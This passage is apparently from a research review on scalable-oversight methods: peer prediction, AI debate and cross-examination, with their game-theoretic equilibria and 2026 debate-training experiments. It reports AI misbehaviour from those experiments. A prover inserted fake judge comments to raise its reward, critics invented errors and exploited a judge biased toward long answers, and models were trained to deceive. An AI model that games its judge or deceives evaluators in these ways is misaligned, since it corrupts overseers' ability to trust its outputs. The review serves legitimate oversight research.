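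Chen and colleagues prove that judges' average regret shrinks to zero and that their strategies converge to an honest equilibrium. But they assume that every judge stays close to a truthful reference strategy throughout, so the proof covers only judges that start out honest or nearly so. The full game also has equilibria in which judges always give the same report or swap the labels.

The method adjusts the probabilities of the models' verdicts over 10 rounds without changing the models' weights. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the judges' majority vote was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best of four other methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. On the much harder GPQA, it scored 22.5%, compared with 18.1%, though guessing among the four options would give 25%.

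On MMLU, the weakest judge improved from 42.4% to 69.0% and the strongest from 62.7% to 68.2%, and all three ended within a point of each other. But many rewards for agreement would bring judges closer together. No other method in the experiment had the three judges adjust to one another under a different score, so the results don't show how much the determinant itself contributed.

### Training a model under weak supervision

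Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed a version for long written answers, which rarely match word for word. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is:

log(probability after seeing its answer) − log(probability before)

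For example, if the expert's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the participant scores log 2, or about 0.69. An informative answer should help the expert predict what other informed participants will say. If everyone starts with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. An equilibrium in which participants consistently relabel every answer can give the same score, because the relabelled answers carry the same information.

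Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs, and an expert with only 135 million parameters, to train the model to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

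The experiment scored a fixed set of answers from four participants, three of them honest. It therefore shows that the scores can point a model back towards the truth when most of its peers are honest. It doesn't test where several models would end up if they all kept training on each other's answers.

Smaller experts often worked better. An expert with 360 million parameters scored an honest 7-billion-parameter model above a deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions, while a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44.3%. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can predict an answer without help, so it learns little from the other participant. Experts with 3 and 7 billion parameters also tended to score wrong answers slightly higher than right ones when most participants were no larger than the expert. The correlation between score and correctness was −0.16 for the largest expert, compared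 with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of the same size.

The number of deceptive participants also mattered. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. The 360-million-parameter expert gave mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. With that expert, a participant that switched from honesty to deception on its own generally scored lower as a result, even when the other three were deceptive. This is encouraging because it suggests that shared deception wasn't an equilibrium there. But these participants were following instructions to deceive and had not been trained to coordinate their lies.

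### When models share errors

Models can also coordinate on something unrelated to the truth. Suppose half of the answers are long, length is unrelated to correctness, and both models label only the long answers "right". Their labels always match on the same task and match half the time on different tasks, so the cross-task correction gives them 0.5, compared with 0.2 for honest labeling. The determinant score gives them 0.0625, compared with 0.01. If only one model switched back to honest labeling, it would get zero under either score.

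Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no payment rule based only on the reports can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium when the designer doesn't know how the signals are distributed. Any such rule pays more for reporting some irrelevant signal than for reporting honestly in at least some settings.

Shared mistakes can raise rewards even if every model is honest. Two models that are each right 82% of the time and make independent errors match about 70% of the time. If they made all the same errors, they would always match, and their reward under the cross-task correction would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 with no gain in accuracy. Training on this reward would encourage models to become more alike.

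Chen and colleagues assume that their judges' errors are independent because the judges process each question separately. But separate models can learn the same misconception from similar training data, and two of their three judges came from the same family, Qwen. Qiu and colleagues prove that their method approximately works for models with different beliefs, but only if the pool of models is large and their beliefs vary independently. Copies of one model don't meet this condition, because they often agree even on questions that have no correct answer, as described earlier. A developer could measure how often models make the same errors on questions with known answers, and choose the models whose errors overlap least.

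Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend using trusted graders to check a random share of the reports. A reporter whose report is checked earns more for agreeing with the trusted grader, and the others earn a flat amount. Honesty is then the best choice whatever the other reporters do, provided the reward covers the effort of judging carefully. They show that this needs fewer checks than combining trusted graders with any of the peer prediction schemes they considered.

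The example of the long answers shows why. Suppose a trusted grader also matches an honest model 70% of the time and ignores length. If the developer applies the cross-task correction to every report, using the trusted grader for a share c of them and the other model for the rest, the reward is 0.2 for honesty and 0.5(1 − c) for reporting length. Honesty gets the larger reward only if the grader checks more than 60% of the reports. If unchecked reports get a fixed reward instead, matching the other model doesn't increase it, so even a small share of checks favours honesty if judging carefully takes no extra effort.

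## What other rule changes remove dishonest equilibria?

A small bonus for proofs, an opponent with checkable evidence, and a rule that stops the judge favouring the first speaker can each remove a particular bad equilibrium, but none removes them all. Adding a second speaker who can offer only words does not remove the babbling equilibrium.

### A small bonus for proofs

In the proof game with 60% of answers right, a judge that accepts everything gives the prover no reason to attach proofs. Suppose the prover gets a reward of 1 for acceptance, and the developer adds 0.01 for each valid proof. A right answer then earns 1.01 with a proof and 1 without, so the prover attaches a proof to every right answer. All the answers without proofs are then wrong, so the judge rejects them, and the game moves to the separating equilibrium. If producing a proof lowers the prover's payoff by 0.05, the bonus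 has to be larger than 0.05.

One pooling equilibrium remains even with the bonus. In it, the judge would reject any answer that came with a proof, so the prover would earn 0.01 by attaching one and 1 by leaving it off. The prover therefore never attaches a proof, and the judge's rule never lowers its accuracy. Requiring the judge to accept valid proofs removes this equilibrium. That requirement has no effect on its own when 60% of answers are right, but together with the bonus it removes all pooling equilibria.

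A very small bonus may take a long time to work. Under the replicator equation, when the judge accepts nearly everything, the odds that a right answer comes with a proof grow at a rate proportional to the bonus minus the payoff lost by producing a proof. If producing a proof loses no payoff, a bonus of 0.01 takes ten times as long as a bonus of 0.1 to raise the share of proofs above one third, the point at which the judge starts to change.

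The bonus also fails if the prover can earn it with a fake proof. Suppose faking a proof lowers the prover's payoff by 0.3. Once the judge rejects answers without proofs, the prover earns 0.71 for a wrong answer with a fake proof and nothing for a wrong answer without one. The prover therefore attaches a proof to every answer. The judge accepts them all, and 60% of the proofs are real, so the judge is right 60% of the time, as before.

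### Games in which every equilibrium is acceptable

Economists call this goal full implementation, which means designing a game so that every equilibrium, not just one, gives an acceptable outcome. Eric Maskin began the modern study of the subject in the 1970s.

If players have the same preferences and available messages in two situations, they are playing the same game, with the same equilibria. A prover that always wants acceptance has the same preferences whether its answer is right or wrong, and so do debaters who only want to win. No rule can therefore ensure that their words alone distinguish right answers from wrong ones in every equilibrium. The proof bonus avoids this limit because only right answers have proofs.

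Where preferences do differ, Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, prove that a designer can get almost any desired outcome with a probability as close to 1 as they like, if there are three or more players who all know the true situation. Their design avoids the "integer games" that earlier designs often relied on, in which players who disagree compete to name the highest number, so that no disagreement can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, get the desired outcome exactly by adding fines, which can be as small as the designer likes.

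Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, use a two-player game to explain how a small fine can be enough. Each player gets 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. The designer, who wants both to choose blue, splits the game into eight choices, each worth an eighth of the points, and imposes a 90-point fine on whoever chooses red earliest, or on both players if they tie.

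A player who opens with red is certain to be fined. If the other player also opens with red, switching to blue loses 60 points but avoids the 90-point fine. If the other player opens with blue, switching gains 30 points. So neither player should open with red. Once both know this, the same argument applies to the second choice, and so on to the eighth.

Real players didn't follow the argument that far. In Sefton and Yavaş's experiment, players made 4, 8 or 12 choices in each of 14 paid rounds. With 8 or 12 choices, players chose only blue about one time in thirty over the last seven rounds. They typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red. With 4 choices, where the theory doesn't guarantee blue, 29 of the 30 players chose only blue in the final round. In a second experiment, where both players earned more from blue, the scheme worked better, though the theory still predicted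 behaviour poorly.

Reinforcement learners might get further than these players because they could eliminate bad choices by trial rather than by reasoning. Once nobody opens with red, picking red on the second choice starts to lose reward. But the theorems would still require several systems that know the truth and have preferences that depend on it.

### Evidence that nobody can hide

If a sender can prove what it knows, it may end up revealing everything, a result called unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them, and a buyer who decides how much to buy. In one Nash equilibrium, the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom considers this equilibrium unreasonable and requires the buyer to act on whatever a report shows. He proves that the salesman discloses everything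 relevant in every remaining equilibrium.

In the proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so the buyer's equilibrium estimate of a product is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. The buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if they were too high for some products, they would have to be too low for others. Since none can be too low, every estimate must equal the one under full disclosure.

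This relies on sales rising whenever the buyer's estimate does, so it doesn't apply to a yes-or-no judge that already accepts everything.

Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Suppose instead that a prover has run a perfectly reliable test on 50 of its 100 answers, and that for each of these it can show the result or claim it never ran the test. The judge reports the probability that each answer is right, and the prover wants this to be high. Sixty of the answers are right, including 30 of the 50 tested. The prover shows the 30 passes and claims it never tested the 20 answers that failed, so the judge can't tell them apart from the 50 it really didn't test. Of these 70 answers without a result, 30 are right, so the judge reports 43% for each.

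Hiding a failed test thus raises the judge's estimate from 0 to 43%, so the equilibrium is no longer fully revealing. If the prover had tested 90% of its answers, hiding a failure would raise the estimate only to 13%. If the developer logged every test the prover ran, the prover couldn't hide a failed one, but a log can't record what a model has worked out without using a tool.

A judge with limited attention also loses information. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. The buyer isn't fooled on average but can't tell mediocre hidden facts from terrible ones.

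### An opponent with evidence

An opponent can reveal what the prover would rather hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1986 result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that, when messages are verifiable, the truth is fully revealed if, whatever it is, some sender wants it known.

Suppose the proof game has an opponent, Bob, who wants the judge to reject every answer and can show a checkable flaw in any wrong one. When 60% of answers are right, the judge accepts by default. The prover has no reason to prove anything, but Bob gains by exposing every wrong answer, so the judge gets every case right. When 40% are right, the judge rejects by default, and the prover gains by proving its right answers. In both cases, the player harmed by a wrong default has the evidence to correct it and a reason to show that evidence. This removes the bad equilibria without a bonus, again provided that the judge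 responds sensibly to evidence.

Milgrom and Roberts find in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between senders is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, while a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need it. Competition also depends on Bob finding the flaws. If he can find only half of them, the judge's accuracy is 80% when 60% of answers are right.

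*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence lowers a sender's payoff, each sender may disclose less because the other is disclosing more. Adding a sender can then leave the judge worse off. When hiding evidence lowers their payoffs instead, more disclosure by one sender encourages more by the other. A developer would therefore do better to penalise debaters for hiding evidence than for the length of what they show.

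### A second speaker with only words

Two experts can be more informative than one even if neither can prove anything. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, study a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps but doesn't reveal everything, and allowing a rebuttal can then produce full revelation.

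*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that when there is more than one issue, the experts can generally reveal everything without a rebuttal, however large the conflict of interest. For example, suppose a judge must estimate the cost and the benefit of a project. One expert wants an accurate estimate of the cost but an inflated one of the benefit, and the other wants an accurate estimate of the benefit but an inflated one of the cost. The judge takes the cost from the first expert and the benefit from the second. Each expert then affects only the estimate it wants to be accurate, so neither gains by lying.

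Other pairs of biases work too, because the judge can look for a combination of the two numbers that each expert has no reason to misreport. This fails if the biases lie along the same line. Debaters with strictly opposed payoffs compete over a single verdict, so neither can be trusted on any part of it.

In the laboratory, full revelation depended on how the issues were framed. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, had two experts advise a decision maker on two issues, with 129,600 possible combinations. When each expert was unbiased on one issue, just under a quarter of decisions were exactly right and many others were close. When both experts were biased on both issues, the decision makers did much worse. The experts exaggerated consistently enough that a careful decision maker could have corrected for it, but the decision makers ignored what one issue revealed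 about the other.

Vespa and Wilson also cite a theoretical result that full revelation may be impossible if the possible values have limits, because two reports can then imply a combination outside those limits, and the judge has to decide how to respond. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies a judge who faces such limits and is also unsure how the experts are biased.

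Babbling is still an equilibrium in all these models, as it is in any cheap-talk game. Adding a second speaker who is also limited to cheap talk can improve the best equilibrium, but it doesn't remove the worst.

### Who answers first

Demski's trusting judge believed Alice because she answered first and was nearly always right. Suppose she is right 95% of the time, and Bob makes an objection that is three times as likely to hold up if she is wrong as if she is right. The judge's probability that she is wrong rises only from 5% to 14%, so Bob still loses. If the two debaters were equally likely to be right, the same objection would raise that probability from 50% to 75%, and Bob would win.

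In *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use rules that treat the two debaters alike. Both debaters move at the same time, argue for their own positions, and can attack each other's arguments. The researchers wanted to prevent first- and last-mover advantages. They had also noticed that an honest debater did worse when it could only attack its opponent's misleading framework.

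Demski objected that if both debaters are the same network, simultaneous answers will often be identical, which leaves nothing to debate. Forcing the answers to differ could move both away from the best one. Kovařík suggested calling identical answers a draw, which gives a weaker training signal but might produce better equilibria.

Hiding the order from the judge avoids the problem of identical answers, since Bob can still see Alice's answer and choose another. But the debaters may reveal the order themselves. Alice could argue that Bob seems to have picked his answer to resemble hers, or point to activity in Bob's network showing that he had read hers first. Banning such arguments would also rule out some useful checks on the debaters.

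On questions with two possible answers, a developer can instead toss a coin to decide which debater defends which answer. Each debater then defends the right answer half the time on average, even if the developer doesn't know which answers are right. The objection is that many questions that look like yes-or-no questions have answers like "it depends". Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, proposed having the debaters defend answers to entirely different questions, with the judge choosing the better-defended answer. Demski thought this solved his problem, though comparing answers is probably easier when they address the same question.

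### Resampling identical answers

When both debaters give the same answer, another option is to draw new answers until they differ. This targets the outcome in which both debaters always give the same answer, right or wrong, and neither has to defend it.

If the developer also draws a new question each time, training skips every question on which the debaters agree, including any they both get wrong. If the developer keeps the same question, it can take many draws to get two different answers. For example, if both debaters give the same usual answer 99% of the time and the same alternative 1% of the time, their answers differ only once in about 50 draws. Demski added that most alternatives will be worse than the usual answer early in training, so the network may learn to stop varying its answers before it finds a better one.

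One reply was that near-total agreement probably means training is finished. If it isn't, the developer can force the answers to differ and weight each result by how likely the debaters were to give those answers. The developer can also reward varied answers at first and slowly withdraw the reward. These are standard ways to encourage exploration, but they help only if the debater with the better answer can defend it.

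### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often survived by being ambiguous. In one physics question, about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement may increase, but that doesn't show that the total displacement does. If it includes the air, it doesn't sink, because the air escapes. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

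Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which step would be attacked. The honest debater attacks the conclusion if the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, and the first step if the copy says that the air is included. If repeated questions get different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. If the copy evades the question, the opponent can't then rely on the claim it refused to explain.

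In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but it doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, where a debater commits to every step of an argument and nobody can find the false step.

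They worry that cross-examination could leave the game with no equilibrium. They compare it to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if their moves differ. Opponents can predict and beat a team that always plays the same move, but teammates who randomise separately usually fail to match. If each team counts as one player, no strategy is stable, so training might never settle.

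This instability is less of a concern where honesty has a clear advantage. The rules treat the debaters alike, so if an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, neither of two honest debaters can gain by lying, and honesty on both sides is an equilibrium.

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies, so exposing a lie wins the debate. This rule is meant to remove the equilibrium in which debaters don't challenge each other because the judge discounts challenges. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that both debaters may lie early in training, and that the rule may then give neither a reason to lie less. One reader replied that the more blatant liar would probably be caught first, so training would still favour lying less. That argument depends on judges rewarding a debater who exposes a lie, even when the liar dismisses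 the point as irrelevant.

The table compares the changes, with "argument" meaning that the case rests on reasoning without a theorem or an experiment.

| Change | Equilibrium removed | Equilibrium left standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for valid proofs | Pooling without proofs, if the judge accepts valid proofs | Pooling on fake proofs, if fakes earn the bonus | Calculation in the proof game |
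| Many small choices with a fine | All but the desired one | None in theory, but players often keep to the focal outcome | Theorems; Sefton and Yavaş's experiment |
| Evidence and a judge who notices concealment | Hiding bad news | Hiding bad news, if evidence might not exist | Milgrom's theorem |
| Opponent with evidence | Pooling on the judge's default verdict | Errors that neither side can expose | Theorem; calculation in the proof game |
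| Second speaker with only words | None | Babbling | Theorems; Vespa and Wilson's experiment |
| Simultaneous answers or hidden order | Judge always trusts the first speaker | Both debaters give the same wrong answer | Argument |
| Resampling identical answers | Agreement that nobody has to defend | Agreement on an error, if better answers are too rare or hard to defend | Argument |
| Cross-examination | Switching between meanings | Obfuscated arguments | Theorem for unlimited debaters; informal trials |
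| Judge assumes one debater is honest | Judge discounts challenges, so nobody makes them | Lies that neither debater can expose | Argument |

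## What has happened when language models were trained to debate?

In two experiments from 2026, debate training made language models' answers more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge unless the rules constrained it. A third experiment, on prover-estimator debate, produced almost no learning. None of the three shows which of several equilibria training selects. The first two used a fixed judge and opposed payoffs, so all equilibria give the same score, and the third probably never reached an equilibrium.

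### Early training on reading comprehension

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported one of the few debate runs with a trained judge. Each question had two possible answers and was about a passage the judge couldn't see. A model based on Claude 2 wrote an argument for each answer, and a program marked which quotations in the arguments were genuine. The model earned more reward for an argument the more strongly the judge favoured that side, and the judge was trained to predict the right answer from the arguments. Over 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

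This judge already got some information from the arguments before training began. The run therefore shows training improving an informative outcome, but it gives little evidence about whether training could escape an outcome in which the judge ignores the debaters. The conditions were also favourable, because the judge was trained on correct answers and could rely on quotations being genuine.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the earlier gain as not significant and its own as the first clear improvement in judge accuracy from debate training. In both projects, the researchers assigned the sides, so debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Neither project could therefore show whether debaters who choose their own answers learn to choose true ones.

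### Adding a critic to a fixed judge

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice chooses her own answer to a competition math problem before Bob criticises it. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the problems on its own. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below the judge's and soon passes it.

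When Alice trained against the judge without a critic, her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. With Bob as the critic, it peaked at 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob as the critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

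Some of this stability may come from slower learning, which could delay the exploitation of the judge. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would help separate this effect from the critic's. The peaks also come from few runs: three without a critic, four with one, and a single run on correct answers.

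To check whether the players had stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues paired each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved against a given Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a given Alice for about the first 25%. Neither improved consistently after that, and they showed no clear sign of cycling.

Play near an equilibrium would look like this, but the test pits each player only against closely related opponents from the same run. A stronger test would freeze Alice and train a new Bob against her, as Anil and colleagues did with provers and verifiers. Bob may have had room to improve. He learned to tell Alice's right solutions from her wrong ones when the researchers trained him on correct labels, but he learned only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge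 was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

### What happened without a word limit

These results depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words for Bob's criticism. In preliminary runs without this limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

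Choosing a better equilibrium would not fix this, because the payoffs are exactly opposed apart from penalties for breaking the length and format rules. If Bob has a criticism that makes the judge reject any solution, right or wrong, then Alice scores close to zero at every equilibrium and gains nothing by being right. The problem comes from the fixed judge, so solving it requires a better judge or a change to the rules, such as the word limit. Kenton and colleagues expect that, by default, debate training will end with the debaters exploiting the judge. They also note that a short limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

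Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and called flaws catastrophic. Kenton and colleagues deliberately accept some dishonesty from him, comparing him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. By that standard, an equilibrium in which Bob lies is acceptable as long as Alice's answers are right.

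It is less clear that Bob needs to train at all. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't train was no better than having no critic. But they cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by picking the best of many sampled responses and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising the critic added little.

### Starting from different prompts

Kenton and colleagues ran a limited test of different starting points by changing the prompts. They prompted Bob either to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against Alice. With the first prompt, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and both prompts led to the same nitpicking. Likewise, when they prompted Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak.

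The reward therefore mattered more than the starting prompt. The researchers say this was a mild test, because the model could already solve many of the problems and only had to learn to ignore an instruction. A model that had learned to mislead through long training might be harder to change.

One difference lasted when the researchers weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it. The judge could not reason before its verdict and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. Alice's accuracy still recovered, but Bob kept inventing errors, the judge kept believing him, and its verdicts were worse than in the runs with ordinary prompts. Bob may have had several stable ways to play, or training may not have finished. Training a fresh Bob against the same Alice would help show which explanation is right.

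Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about collusion. They hope to start with models that don't collude and to train them so that small steps towards collusion aren't rewarded. They don't claim that debate would control models already inclined to deceive the judge together, and their experiments don't test models that have learned to collude.

### A critic that attacks correct answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which Alice's accuracy rose while the judge got worse. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious criticisms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

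Alice can improve under a bad judge if correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones. Suppose that, after Bob's attack, the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 3% of incorrect ones. The judge wrongly rejects 90% of correct solutions, but Alice's average reward is still more than three times as high when she is correct. If Bob gets better and the judge rejects every solution, Alice no longer has an incentive to be correct, which seems to have happened in the runs without a word limit.

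Wells and colleagues used easier math problems than Kenton and colleagues did. Their starting model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, could already solve and judge most of them. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the model's weights. Their tight limit on Bob's words may matter as much as any of these differences, since their own critic also overwhelmed the judge without it. Both experiments mainly show what happens when a critic trains against a fixed judge's errors.

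### Prover-estimator debate that barely trained

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play a version of prover-estimator debate, where the estimator gives a probability to each of the prover's subclaims. The claims were answers to reading-comprehension questions. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Larger outside models checked the final subclaims.

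The estimator trained in every iteration on whether the subclaims were true, while the prover trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration. The longest 1-billion-parameter runs had 100 iterations, so the prover got about 20 updates. Its distance from the starting model hardly changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the passage.

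The abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or "collapse into non-informative equilibria". There is little evidence for either. The prover barely changed from its starting model, so it had not learned to exploit anything, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

An estimator that always answers 0.5 is at an equilibrium only if it can't do better, and this one probably could. Its loss was the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 per subclaim. An estimator that could tell true subclaims from false ones 80% of the time, and answered 0.8 or 0.2 accordingly, would have an average loss of 0.16. The passage should have made this possible unless the subclaims were too muddled to judge. Some were, since the prover's subclaims in the sample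 debate had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

A failure to learn explains these results at least as well as an uninformative equilibrium does. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among its likely causes. They also trained the estimator directly on true labels, whereas in the theory the two players' payoffs are opposed. They propose to train the estimator alone until it is accurate, then freeze it and train the prover. If the prover then learned, but joint training from that point still drifted back to 0.5, that would be better evidence of an uninformative equilibrium.

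### Does the judge check what the critic says?

A fixed judge gives useful rewards only if it responds differently to true and false criticisms. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured this without training any models. A strong model solved coding or logic problems, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution with no critic.

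The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
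| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges gained nothing, and both checked less when a critic was present. They tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. But in these two pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, so the judge had little to gain from the criticism. Five pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. The first gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

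The same researchers added math problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and found a warning sign even among judges that benefit. For the strongest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

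This critic could agree with the solution and had no reward for winning. A judge does well by mostly adopting such a critic's opinion, but training the critic to win would remove the honesty that the judge relies on. These errors therefore come from a fixed judge, and training could make them worse. They don't show an equilibrium, because neither the critic nor the judge adapted to the other.

Human judges may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged debates that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about little-known technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. These debaters hadn't been trained against their judges either.

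### Learning from verdicts alone

Debaters in training have to discover what convinces the judge, but most theory assumes they already know. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who learn only from the judge's verdicts and never see the correct answers.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly. Alice gives an answer and one of two arguments. If she uses the sound argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob says, but if she uses the weak one, the judge gives Bob's answer. Alice doesn't know which argument is sound, so she starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only when she loses.

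If Bob always disagrees with Alice, she loses 1.5 times on average before she finds the true answer and the sound argument. If Bob instead always gives the same answer as Alice, there is a one in four chance that she starts with the false answer and the weak argument. In that case, the judge confirms the false answer and she repeats it forever.

Echoing is an optimal strategy for Bob if he aims only to limit his losses in the worst case. Against an Alice who always has the true answer and a sound argument, he loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies have the same worst case. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses he could have avoided, which rules out echoing. The outcome is not an equilibrium, because Bob could win every round by disagreeing. It shows how learners can settle on a false answer when one learner's objective is too weak to make it look for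 a better reply.

They also prove that a judge's mistakes can do disproportionate harm, even if the debaters cooperate to find the truth. Suppose the debaters make d mistakes while learning a problem with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus smaller terms. If d is 10 and the judge errs in 1% of debates, the debaters' error rate could be around 10%, give or take a constant factor. This worst case requires the judge's errors to fall where they do the most damage, but training against the judge gives a critic an incentive to look for such places.

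In another of their examples, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters can be wrong half the time. Cooperation here means that both debaters have the goal of finding the truth. A developer can't give them that goal just by giving them a shared reward from a judge who can be fooled.

### The missing experiment

To see which equilibrium training reaches, researchers would have to train the judge together with the debaters and vary how they all behave at the start. The judge could start by either checking criticisms or accepting everything, and the debaters could start by either challenging errors or letting them pass. Researchers would need to run each combination several times, because chance can also affect the result.

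The researchers could then freeze each player in turn and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent did much better than the old one, the run had not reached an equilibrium. If no player could improve but the judge's accuracy depended on the starting point, the runs had reached different equilibria. If every run ended with the same errors, the judge's abilities or the rewards would be the more likely cause.

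Such a judge needs correct answers to train on, at least at first. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge and debaters on tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and continuing to train the debaters on a new kind of task. Researchers would also know the new task's answers, but would use them only to check whether the judge's verdicts stayed accurate.
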